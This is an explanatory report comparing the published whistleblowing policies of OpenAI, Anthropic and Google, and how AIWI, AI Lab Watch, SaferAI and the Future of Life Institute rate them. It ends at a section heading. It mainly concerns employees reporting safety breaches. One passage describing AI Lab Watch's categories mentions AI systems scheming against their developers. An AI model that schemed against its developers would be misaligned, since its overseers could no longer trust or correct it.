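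Google's answer has some merit, because a code of conduct can contain everything in the Future of Life Institute's definition of a whistleblowing policy. Google employees can find out from the code, without logging in, where to take a concern and whether the company forbids retaliation.

Google's internal policies weaken that answer, because if they contain the deadlines it claimed, they also contain much of what a person would want to know before reporting. The institute did not accept Google's description, and its 2026 index lists Google DeepMind as having no public-facing policy. AIWI, which counts a policy as public only if outsiders can meaningfully evaluate the company's commitments, also classes the policy as unpublished. They have the better argument, because someone reading Google's code could not work out what should happen to a report after it arrives, or by when.

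The same reasoning counts somewhat against Anthropic, which also keeps a broad whistleblowing policy internal but gets credit from the institute for a public one. Anthropic still has a stronger claim than Google, because its public document explains how to report a suspected breach of the RSP, what to include, how the company investigates, and how it protects the person who reported. Outsiders can judge that procedure, even though they cannot see the rules for other kinds of misconduct. Google has published nothing similar for any concern about AI.

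The institute's scale separates companies that publish nothing, fragments of a policy, or a full policy. It has a stricter grade for full policies that do not rely on internal documents outsiders cannot read. Google's and Meta's codes of conduct count as fragments. Anthropic has published a complete procedure with a narrow scope, which fits none of the scale's categories. OpenAI has published a full policy, but the policy would miss the stricter grade if the company's handbooks and Behavior Spec are internal, because employees need those documents to know some of what they are supposed to report.

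## What do the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic say?

OpenAI's January 2026 policy has two procedures, one for misconduct and one for dangers from AI. The company investigates credible reports of misconduct and sets itself target dates. It reviews warnings about dangerous models without target dates, and states that these reviews are not formal investigations. Anthropic's published rules contain a single procedure, for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the company promises to investigate every report. The difference matters to anyone who believes a company skipped a required safety test, because OpenAI could handle such a report under either procedure.

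### Whom OpenAI protects

The current policy's contents page lists a revision history, but the document doesn't contain one, so readers have to compare the old and new texts to see what changed.

OpenAI's three-page policy of October 2024 applied to officers, employees and "extended workers", such as contractors. The current version also covers agents, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI now asks extended workers to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer will then inform OpenAI "as appropriate". For example, a contractor who sees a fellow contractor invent test results should start with the firm that employs them both, but can go straight to OpenAI after seeing its engineers skip a test.

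The policy's main text does not mention former employees, even though departing staff set off the disputes of 2024. They appear only in the country appendix, under the European Union, along with job applicants, shareholders, suppliers and people who help someone else to report. So the policy covers an engineer who has resigned in an EU country where the appendix applies, but does not mention one who has resigned in California. A company can still hurt people after they leave, for example with a bad reference, a lawsuit or a threat to their equity like the one in OpenAI's old exit papers.

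OpenAI protects reports made in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It does not protect people who report something they know to be false. Neither statement covers a person who is sincere but mistaken if OpenAI considers the belief unreasonable. In 2024 the company promised protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated", but it has since dropped that phrase. A reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong, so the new definition probably protects most of the same people. But experts disagree about what a model could do if misused, and a company that finds a warning far-fetched could dispute whether the person who raised it had a reasonable belief.

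OpenAI's ban on retaliation has otherwise become broader. The 2024 text did not define retaliation, and it protected people who raised a concern or took part in an investigation. OpenAI now defines retaliation to include action meant to discourage others from reporting, and it also protects people who help a colleague report or who refuse to take part in misconduct.

### Reporting inside and outside OpenAI

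In its current policy, OpenAI advises people who disagree with a decision to consider whether the decision-makers meant well, reasoned soundly and held a meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice in a research company, where people argue about risk every day. It is less helpful to someone who thinks the company has broken a rule, since a well-meant and thoroughly debated decision can still break one.

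OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns during ordinary work, such as research discussions and launch meetings, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or whose colleagues have not listened, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance also manages. Staff have more options for reporting misconduct, and the revision added a security investigations team and, in some countries, a grievance committee. The policy gives employees no way to take a safety concern straight to the board.

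OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to find out who had sent an anonymous report, but the current policy has no such ban. Instead, OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity and relies on having no access to the technical data behind Integrity Line reports. Having no access protects reporters better than a rule against searching the data, but the old rule also covered a manager who tried to guess a name from the details of a report. The current policy doesn't explicitly forbid such guessing, though it would still be retaliation if the manager then punished the person.

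OpenAI also removed its request that people not conduct their own review or investigation, which helps whistleblowers. Gathering evidence is still risky, because the policy's examples of misconduct include creating or using unauthorised communication channels, and taking OpenAI's documents outside its IT system unless the law protects doing so. Someone who wanted to copy a test log for a lawyer would need to know beforehand whether the law protected them.

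OpenAI has strengthened its wording on outside reports. In 2024 it wrote that it did not prohibit anyone from going to agencies that enforce the law. It now promises staff that they are free to do so and protects them from retaliation if they report in good faith. It has also added Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline to the places it lists for outside reports. OpenAI describes the hotline as a place to report failures to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The new text no longer expressly allows people to give agencies documents and refers only to reporting concerns.

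Outside safety groups do not count as authorities. According to KJZZ, Mikita Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to such groups. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, while OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

The country appendix adds terms for the European Union, Ireland, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the EU, OpenAI promises not to reveal the identity of a person who reports beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, except where the law requires it. Staff there can also ask for a meeting with Compliance. The appendix lists three situations in which EU law may protect someone who goes to the media or a civil society group:

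- the person reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in the time the law allows;
- the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger;
- the person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that someone might hide or destroy the evidence.

The entry for Ireland lists more kinds of wrongdoing, including attempts to conceal it, and gives the names of several regulators. The entry for India covers only sexual harassment. In South Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of people who report harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates it may have to give a name to government investigators. Several entries cite the wrong sections of the main text.

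The United Kingdom is not on the list. OpenAI says it leaves out countries that have no additional law, whose law does not apply to OpenAI, or whose law contains no additional terms. Britain has its own law on protected disclosures, as the dispute over Google DeepMind's contracts showed, so presumably OpenAI thinks this law adds nothing to the main text. An employee in London can't tell from the policy whether that is right.

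### Misconduct and AI safety concerns

OpenAI's 2024 policy already separated these subjects, though less clearly. Its investigators handled alleged breaches of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook. Concerns about "business or policy decisions", including research plans and product launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject. Under that policy, a complaint that a launch was too dangerous could go to the people who had planned it.

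The revision puts Compliance in charge of safety concerns. Compliance consults experts on the subject and can refer a concern to senior leaders, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel that reviews evidence about severe risks. This is a clear improvement on the 2024 text, which set out no path to the board for a concern about a launch.

If an allegation of misconduct is credible, OpenAI assigns it to an investigation team. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In 2024 it set no dates and promised feedback only case by case, to people who gave their names.

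The update doesn't have to include the investigation's result, and OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline, but the policy doesn't specify who that is when the report is about a senior executive. In 2024 OpenAI had a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee. It now writes that it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

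When Compliance reviews a safety concern, OpenAI says the goal is to determine "whether the right decision makers are making or have made ..." with sufficient information, not whether anyone did wrong. Compliance may escalate the concern, but it need not take the matter further if it concludes that the concern is about a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people are involved. The employee will be told when the review has ended, but OpenAI promises to communicate outcomes only "to the extent appropriate".

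There are good reasons for a lighter procedure. Two competent researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to launch, and neither has broken a rule. An investigation with interviews and possible discipline would make colleagues defensive and might discourage people from raising doubts early. A quick review that gives the SAG missing information could also stop a bad launch sooner than an investigation.

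These reasons do not apply to a broken rule, because an investigator can check the records to see, for example, whether the company ran a required test. Yet OpenAI lists breaches of its own safety rules both as AI safety concerns and as misconduct. Its first example of an AI safety concern is "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", and its examples of misconduct include breaking the law on AI safety and "intentional violations" of company policies on developing, testing or using AI safely.

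The word "intentional" is new; the 2024 list of things to report included any violation of those policies. An employee could still argue that a careless breach is misconduct, because OpenAI's general definition includes any conduct that violates company policy and the list of examples is not exhaustive. A company lawyer could answer that the more specific wording should prevail. Someone who discovers a missing test will seldom know whether a colleague left it out on purpose, and finding out would normally take an investigation.

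OpenAI forbids retaliation against someone who refuses to take part in misconduct, but it does not promise the same protection to an engineer who refuses to work on a launch that raises only an AI safety concern.

OpenAI makes a stronger promise in its *Preparedness Framework*. Any employee can use the Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible breach of the framework, and OpenAI says it will "track and appropriately investigate" the report and take corrective action if it proves correct. The framework links to the 2024 policy, so OpenAI made this promise before it said that its reviews of safety concerns are not formal investigations. The two statements are compatible if Compliance does investigate reported breaches but doesn't call the investigations formal. An employee who wants more than a review of who made the decision has reason to quote the framework in the report.

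### Anthropic's single procedure

Anthropic published its *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* in December 2025. According to AIWI's summary at the time, staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went directly to Anthropic's president.

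Anthropic also classed internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected from retaliation, although AIWI wanted to know on what legal basis. Anthropic committed to checking that people follow the policy through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews, but AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure. OpenAI's policy contains no comparable commitment.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for outsiders to report flaws in its products: a form for security vulnerabilities, a programme that invites people to look for bugs, and an email address to which users can report jailbreaks and other safety issues. None is designed for someone who suspects that the company has broken its own safety rules.

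Anthropic gave staff the updated reporting policy in February and released the public version on 24 March, according to its log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026). This explains the two dates in the Future of Life Institute's index. The policy now lets people ask informally about a possible breach, which should help those who have noticed something odd but are not ready to accuse a colleague.

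Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, sets minimum standards for the reporting process. It guarantees staff a choice between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is a board member, so the route to the president would satisfy this rule. She is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, which makes her an awkward recipient for a complaint that involves him.

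The chief executive is likely to be involved in many serious complaints. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are, and decide whether the assessment is good enough for a launch to go ahead. The officer also interprets the RSP when its meaning is unclear. Someone who reports that a launch broke the RSP may therefore be writing to the person who approved the launch and would normally decide whether the RSP allowed it. The board route is meant for this situation, but it works only if somebody recognises that a complaint about a launch is also a complaint about the officer.

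Anthropic promises more than OpenAI about how it will handle reports internally. It commits to investigating promptly, correcting any confirmed breach, and documenting both the report and its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of potential noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may also inform the public. The updates on unsubstantiated reports let the board notice if management rejects every report. OpenAI's board might not notice this, because OpenAI's staff decide which reports to send it.

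The RSP does not define "promptly" as a number of days, and its section on noncompliance does not commit Anthropic to sending an acknowledgement, an update or an explanation to the person who reported. OpenAI's misconduct procedure is better for that person on these points.

Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop or discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, people must remain free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI's old exit agreement forbade both, and its published policy does not address contracts.

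About once a year, Anthropic is supposed to commission an outside review of whether it has kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. A reviewer could check, for example, whether the quarterly updates reached the board. Under the RSP, the review covers only procedure, so it would not assess whether Anthropic reached the right conclusion about a particular report.

### A skipped test at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI looks through the records of a model the company launched last week and finds no results for an automated test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A colleague tells her the team ran out of time. She does not know whether somebody decided to leave the test out or forgot about it.

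The table shows what she could expect from each of OpenAI's procedures, and what the RSP would promise her at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can receive the report | Manager, Compliance, human resources, legal team, security investigators or Integrity Line | Colleagues in ordinary work, Compliance or Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the officer is the subject |
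| Acknowledgement | Target of two business days | No date | No date |
| Later news | Update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice that the review has ended | None promised |
| What the company examines | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people decided with enough information | Whether Anthropic failed to comply with the RSP |
| What the board learns | Audit Committee may hear of serious cases | Safety and Security Committee may hear of it | Quarterly updates on all reports |

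She first has to find out whether OpenAI was required to run the test. OpenAI's framework requires every covered model to go through a set of automated tests before launch, and the results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It covers minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if they turn out to be significantly more capable than expected. The SAG decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases. More thorough "deep dive" research is optional, so skipping it would not be a breach.

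She can check some of this without accusing anyone. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. If the summary includes the supposedly missing test, her colleague was probably wrong; otherwise, she can cite the summary in a report instead of relying on hearsay.

How an employee describes a problem could affect how OpenAI handles her report. If she reports an intentional breach on a Monday, OpenAI should aim to acknowledge it by Wednesday and give her an update within 30 days. If Compliance treats the same facts as an AI safety concern, neither target applies. The policy does not specify who chooses between the procedures when a report fits both, or whether she can challenge the choice. Even under the misconduct procedure, she could not count on a later check for retaliation, because OpenAI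 mentions those checks only for "certain types of concerns". Its examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace.

Her report could also fall under the misconduct procedure on legal grounds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and European rules, describes a set of automated tests that models must go through before launch. If leaving one out breaks the law, her report concerns misconduct even if nobody intended the omission, because the word "intentional" applies only to breaches of company policy. She would do well to cite both frameworks. The legal argument would be much weaker if the missing test concerned manipulation, such as influence operations, because OpenAI says its approach to assessing that risk is at an early stage and thinks monitoring after launch may work better than testing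 before it.

The procedure also determines who decides her case. A misconduct investigator would try to find out whether someone broke a rule, then agree the outcome with a manager. Compliance, reviewing a safety concern, would ask whether the right people knew enough when they approved the launch.

Asking that question should be useful if a junior team forgot the test and the SAG never noticed. Compliance would have a reason to escalate because the people in charge lacked information. The SAG could then handle the matter urgently, since OpenAI's framework provides a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly.

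The review is weakest when OpenAI's leadership made the decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions under the framework and can act without the SAG, whose members the leadership appoints. If he knew that the test was missing and approved the launch anyway, Compliance could truthfully conclude that the right person had decided with sufficient information, even though the company had failed to run a test that its own framework requires. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the policy gives the engineer no direct way to reach either, so she would have to rely on Compliance to pass her concern on.

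An OpenAI employee could take her evidence to the California Attorney General without warning the company. She could also go to Congress or to a federal agency with authority over the matter. She could not assume that the policy protects her if she shows test records to an outside safety group or a newspaper. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in a disclosure that the law protects, and the records might contain trade secrets.

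### The same test at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the engineer would have more trouble showing that the company had to run the test at all. The RSP used to be more specific. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some of the tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy, and run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Readers could recognise them as lapses because the policy had set an interval for testing and named the tasks.

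Since then, Anthropic has moved away from tests fixed in advance because, it says, they can miss new risks and go out of date quickly. It now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, and it relies instead on the arguments and evidence in its Risk Reports. This may well improve testing, because researchers can replace tests that are no longer informative. It also makes a breach harder to prove, since an engineer can't report the company for skipping a test that the RSP doesn't name.

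She would have to look for a broken commitment elsewhere. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap would not help her much, because the company describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. But if a Risk Report described the biological test as complete when she knew that nobody had run it, she could argue that Anthropic had approved the launch on a false basis. She would have a fair chance of seeing the claim, because all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version of each Risk Report, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. If she was unsure whether it amounted to a breach, she could use the informal inquiry route before filing a report.

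An employee could make a formal report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but he would probably have approved the Risk Report himself. She should therefore state that her report concerns his conduct, so that it must also go to a board member. Anthropic would then have to investigate promptly and include her report in its next quarterly update to the board. It would have no deadline for answering her, and the RSP does not specify who decides whether her report is substantiated.

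Arguing that the company broke the law would help an employee at OpenAI, but at Anthropic it could take her report outside the published policy. The RSP covers Anthropic's voluntary commitments, while separate compliance frameworks cover the requirements of laws such as SB 53. Reports of lawbreaking fall under Anthropic's internal whistleblowing policy, which employees can read but the public cannot. Outsiders therefore cannot work out who would receive such a report or how long the company would have to respond.

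She could also use the California Attorney General's hotline, which does not depend on her employer's policy. Anthropic has promised not to use a non-disparagement clause to stop her from raising a safety concern in public, a promise her counterpart at OpenAI does not have. That promise does not release her from a confidentiality agreement. She could tell a journalist that she thought the launch was unsafe, but handing over the test plan might still breach her contract.

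## How have the AI Whistleblower Initiative and AI Lab Watch judged the policies?

AIWI concluded that OpenAI's 2024 policy would probably deter well-informed employees from using it to report safety concerns. It considers the January 2026 revision much better, but says it still lacks an appeals process, clear independence from the legal department and assurance that staff can enforce the company's promises. AIWI has not yet judged Anthropic's policy in the same depth. The last version of AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025, had no category for whistleblowing. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates risk management at AI companies, does score "speak-up culture", but it uses only the companies' safety frameworks, which leads to some odd scores.

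### The evaluation of OpenAI's 2024 policy

AIWI measured OpenAI's three-page policy against Transparency International's voluntary best-practice principles for internal whistleblowing systems and against the EU Whistleblowing Directive, which is law and, AIWI points out, applies to OpenAI too. Among other things, the directive requires larger employers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. AIWI also compared the policy with what OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute about its internal practices. Because those answers are OpenAI's own account, the comparison can reveal contradictions but can't confirm that the system works as described.

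Six outside experts contributed to and reviewed the analysis. Wim Vandekerckhove convened the group behind ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. Sonya Smallets is a San Francisco employment lawyer who specialises in wrongful dismissal, and Jennifer Gibson co-founded Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports tech whistleblowers. Ashley Gjøvik is a former Apple employee who, according to AIWI, faced retaliation after reporting internally. Kosmas Zittel and Detlev Böttcher come from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, AIWI's host. The six know a great deal about how reporting systems fail the people who use them, but AIWI describes none of them as having run one for an employer. Someone with that experience might have had more to say about what the recommendations would cost.

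AIWI credited OpenAI with six strengths: it had published its policy, offered several reporting channels (including an anonymous one with two-way communication), covered many kinds of wrongdoing, threatened discipline for retaliation, included contractors, and mentioned federal authorities. Most of these make it easier to file a report, while AIWI's seven complaints mostly concern what happens after one is filed.

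| AIWI's complaint about the 2024 policy | OpenAI's change in January 2026 | What AIWI still finds missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The legal team's control creates a conflict of interest | Compliance coordinates the handling of reports | Compliance's independence from Legal, human resources and executives |
| No independent governance or oversight | Safety concerns may reach a board committee | Regular reports to the board on how staff use the system |
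| No monitoring or public accountability | None | Performance indicators and public figures |
| No commitment to keep the reporter informed | Target dates for misconduct reports | An appeal for people who disagree with the outcome |
| Unclear whether staff can enforce the protections | None that settles the question | Binding language, or a warning that the promises may be voluntary |
| Confusing scope and recipients | A separate category for AI safety concerns | Whether the experts consulted are internal or external |
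| No documented framework for confidentiality | A consent rule in the EU appendix | The same rule for everyone else |

The complaint about scope is easy to confirm. In 2024 OpenAI asked staff to report breaches of its AI safety policies, but its description of what its investigators handled left those policies out. It was therefore unclear whether OpenAI would investigate a breach of its Preparedness Framework.

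The complaint about the legal team goes further than the policy's wording. OpenAI listed Legal as one of four places to report and as the contact for questions about the policy, but it described the people who investigated only as "dedicated functions", so the wording doesn't show that Legal was in control.

OpenAI already sent certain categories of concern to the board's Audit Committee, but that does not answer the complaint about oversight. A committee that sees only individual cases cannot tell how many other concerns the company dismissed, or what happened to the people who raised them.

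AIWI warned readers not to conclude that OpenAI's system was weaker than its rivals'. The others had not published their policies, which AIWI thought made it unlikely that their systems were stronger. The evidence on Google is mixed. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had firm deadlines at a time when OpenAI had none, but AIWI's campaign page cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three.

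### Eight of thirteen recommendations

AIWI made 13 recommendations to OpenAI and marked five as critical. In its preliminary assessment of the 2026 text, AIWI found that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed eight, including three of the critical ones. Its published summary does not list all 13 or grade them individually. The Information reported that OpenAI had "partially or fully" addressed eight, as reproduced in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances*. That is more favorable to OpenAI than AIWI's own wording, since AIWI describes two of the three critical improvements as partial.

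One partial improvement in OpenAI's new policy is a larger role for Compliance, but staff can still report misconduct to Legal, and a team called Security Legal may lead an investigation. The appendix for the European Union calls Compliance "the impartial function" responsible for overseeing reports, but the main text does not. The change is smaller than it appears if Compliance answers to OpenAI's top lawyer, and the policy does not specify whom it answers to.

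The separate category for AI safety concerns is the other partial improvement. AIWI had complained that employees could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation. OpenAI now states that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, which is clearer but may disappoint employees who want one. In its summary, AIWI welcomes the new review route but does not mention this limit.

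AIWI is most positive about the third change, which sets dates for acknowledging a report, giving an update and checking later for retaliation. Its summary leaves out OpenAI's qualifications and does not make clear that none of these dates applies to AI safety concerns.

A tally of recommendations also doesn't count anything that OpenAI removed, such as its ban on trying to identify people who report anonymously. AIWI's assessment, which it calls a draft, doesn't mention this removal, although confidentiality was one of AIWI's seven complaints.

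### Appeals, confidentiality and the company's lawyers

Under OpenAI's policy, an employee cannot appeal if Compliance decides that a safety concern is a business matter and closes it. AIWI cites direct access to the board's Safety and Security Committee as an example of what is missing. OpenAI could limit such appeals to alleged breaches of its Preparedness Framework, where the question is whether the company followed its own rules. That limit could address an objection OpenAI might raise, that researchers disagree about safety all the time and a board committee cannot settle every argument.

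OpenAI's confidentiality protections depend on where a person works. In EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, OpenAI needs a whistleblower's consent to reveal their identity or details from which someone could deduce it. If the law requires disclosure, OpenAI will warn the person first where the law allows. Elsewhere, the consent rule doesn't apply. OpenAI shares names with "a limited number of people on a strict need-to-know basis" and decides who needs to know. If an engineer in San Francisco gave her name, Compliance could pass it to an expert on her own team without telling her first.

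AIWI also worries about attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Suppose OpenAI dismisses an engineer three weeks after she files a report, and she sues. She has to show that her report was a reason for the dismissal, so she needs evidence of who knew about it and when. If lawyers helped handle the report, OpenAI might refuse to hand over their emails and notes, and AIWI finds no assurance in the policy that it won't. She could still question her manager under oath, because privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. But without those documents she would lack some of the best evidence, even if every lawyer had behaved properly.

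AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down, but employees can't rely on unwritten practices. Some will trust the system too much and put themselves at risk, while others will distrust it and keep quiet about problems the company would have fixed.

### Could an employee enforce the policy?

OpenAI's ban on retaliation protects employees less if they cannot enforce it in court after being dismissed. AIWI argues that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if the company says so explicitly and does not disclaim them in the employment contract. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI says the standard at-will contract terms typically preserve management's full discretion.

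This warning is sound, though the law is a little less absolute. Courts in some US states may treat an employer's written promises to staff as an implied contract. An employee's lawyer could quote OpenAI's statement that it "will protect you from Retaliation" and point out that the policy defines retaliation as action taken because someone exercised their rights under it. The company's lawyers could reply by citing the at-will clause in the employee's contract. Such an express clause is hard to overcome, so the employee would be unwise to count on winning.

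However, a dismissal that violates a whistleblower law is illegal even if the contract makes employment at-will. An employee therefore needs the company's own promise most when no law covers her report.

The 2018 Supreme Court case Digital Realty Trust v. Somers shows how the law can leave out people who report only inside the company. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he reported anything to the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. The Court ruled unanimously against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC.

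AIWI cites the ruling as a reason to get legal advice before reporting internally. The ruling supports that advice better than it supports the argument about enforceability, because the Court interpreted one law and did not consider whether employers must keep their own promises. The ruling also left other protections in place. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. California's labour code protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to someone at the company with the authority to investigate it.

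If an accountant at OpenAI in California finds false revenue figures in material for investors, OpenAI "strongly" encourages her to report them internally. If she reports only internally and loses her job, she has no claim under Dodd-Frank, though she may have one under state law. She can protect herself better by reporting to the SEC at the same time, and OpenAI's policy lets her do so without telling the company.

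A researcher who believes a model is dangerous but knows of no broken law has fewer options. Securities law won't help her unless the company has misled investors. AIWI notes that existing whistleblower laws may not cover certain safety concerns, especially outside California. In that case, she may have only OpenAI's promise to rely on.

People who are not employees can have the same problem. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI's guide for legislators, warns that current laws can exclude volunteers. OpenAI's policy covers anyone who provides services to the company, so an unpaid outside tester could have the company's promise of protection but no legal protection.

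OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that makes its ban on retaliation a binding term of employment. If outsiders demanded this, companies might respond by promising less. LawAI raised a similar worry in a commentary on a draft policy report, saying that companies would have a reason not to adopt strong policies if whistleblower law protected only reports of company policy breaches. This objection has some force for deadlines and procedures, where a late reply could lead to a lawsuit. It is much weaker for retaliation, because a company that does not intend to punish whistleblowers gives up little by making its promise binding.

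### Did the evaluation change OpenAI's policy?

AIWI reports that OpenAI said it was already revising its policy when the evaluation arrived. Yet AIWI describes the new deadlines as "directly addressing our feedback", which implies more influence than AIWI can demonstrate.

If OpenAI's account is true, the evaluation did not start the revision, but it may still have influenced the result, since the two sides discussed the findings afterwards. OpenAI at least partly met eight recommendations, but this does not prove AIWI's influence, because AIWI drew on standards that OpenAI's lawyers had their own reasons to consult. The new policy, dated 12 January 2026, cites the EU directive by number and links to SB 53, which took effect on 1 January. Without a draft from before the evaluation to show which changes came later, AIWI can claim to have identified faults that OpenAI later corrected, but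 not to have caused the corrections.

### The evaluations still to come

In December 2025 AIWI promised in-depth evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, using an assessment framework from Transparency International. A month later it promised to compare OpenAI's new text with international best practice and California law, and to let the company comment before publication. AIWI did not appear to have published any of these by early October 2026. Its most detailed criticism therefore concerns a policy that OpenAI has replaced.

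AIWI's first impression of Anthropic was favourable, mainly because the company had committed to monitoring its reporting system. AIWI added that Anthropic had already shared some informal information on how staff use the system, in a review of its RSP with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. But AIWI withheld judgement on the text until it could learn, among other things, how the published rules relate to Anthropic's unpublished ones. AIWI also left open which law protects internal reports of RSP breaches, so enforceability is uncertain at Anthropic too.

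### AI Lab Watch

The first version of AI Lab Watch, from 2024, counted whistleblowing in its internal governance category. One critic at the time read the category as giving 30% of its points for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements.

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman published a new scorecard with different categories. The copy dated 13 July (AI Lab Watch, 2025) has seven: risk assessment (27% of the total), preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers (21%), supporting safety research (14%), preventing misuse (12%), security (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%). None covers how employees raise concerns. The closest is sharing information, which covers what a company tells outsiders about incidents, risks and its models' abilities. Even if staff reports had counted in that category, they could have changed a company's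 total by at most eight percentage points.

Anthropic came first with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Meta scored 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. OpenAI ranked third even though it was the only one of the seven known to have published a full whistleblowing policy by then, so the ranking had little to do with whistleblowing policies. Stein-Perlman called the scores on particular criteria and the weights "largely judgment calls". He stopped maintaining the site that September, before Anthropic published its reporting rules and before OpenAI revised its own.

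### SaferAI's score for "speak-up culture"

SaferAI has a separate criterion for whether staff can speak up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. "Speak-up culture" is one of three criteria under risk culture. The other two are the commitment of senior leaders and staff awareness of risk.

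Anthropic scored 90% on this criterion, Microsoft and xAI 75% each, and OpenAI 25%. The other eight companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic earned its score with three commitments in the RSP: an anonymous route to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a future policy that would protect people who report and let some reports go to the board, and limits on non-disparagement agreements. Microsoft's framework refers to existing reporting channels that offer anonymity and protection from retaliation.

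OpenAI's low score seems at odds with AIWI's verdict that its whistleblowing policy is the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. But the framework links to the Raising Concerns Policy, and both versions of that policy forbid retaliation. xAI scored three times as high for a few lines in its framework, although it has never published its policy. In late 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that the policy did not explicitly ban any of the kinds of retaliation on the institute's list.

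The percentage scores can be misread. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that a framework does not mention a practice and 100% means that the company has implemented it in exemplary fashion. Yet Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study assesses whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that written commitments may not match what a company does. xAI's 75% therefore shows that its safety framework contains a promise, but not whether employees can safely rely on it. Anthropic's 90% is also out of date. The RSP that SaferAI scored only promised a reporting policy, and Anthropic has since published one and rewritten the RSP.

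## How does the AI Safety Index score the policies, and how far can its numbers be trusted?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored the quality of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy at 5.7 out of 10, Google's at 5.6, OpenAI's at 5.4 and Meta's at 4.7. The other five companies each scored 1.0 or lower. The gap between the leaders and companies such as xAI or DeepSeek is large enough to rely on, at least as a measure of what the companies have disclosed. The order of the top three is unreliable, because an arithmetic slip, a different weighting or a single corrected score is enough to change it.

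### From evidence to a grade

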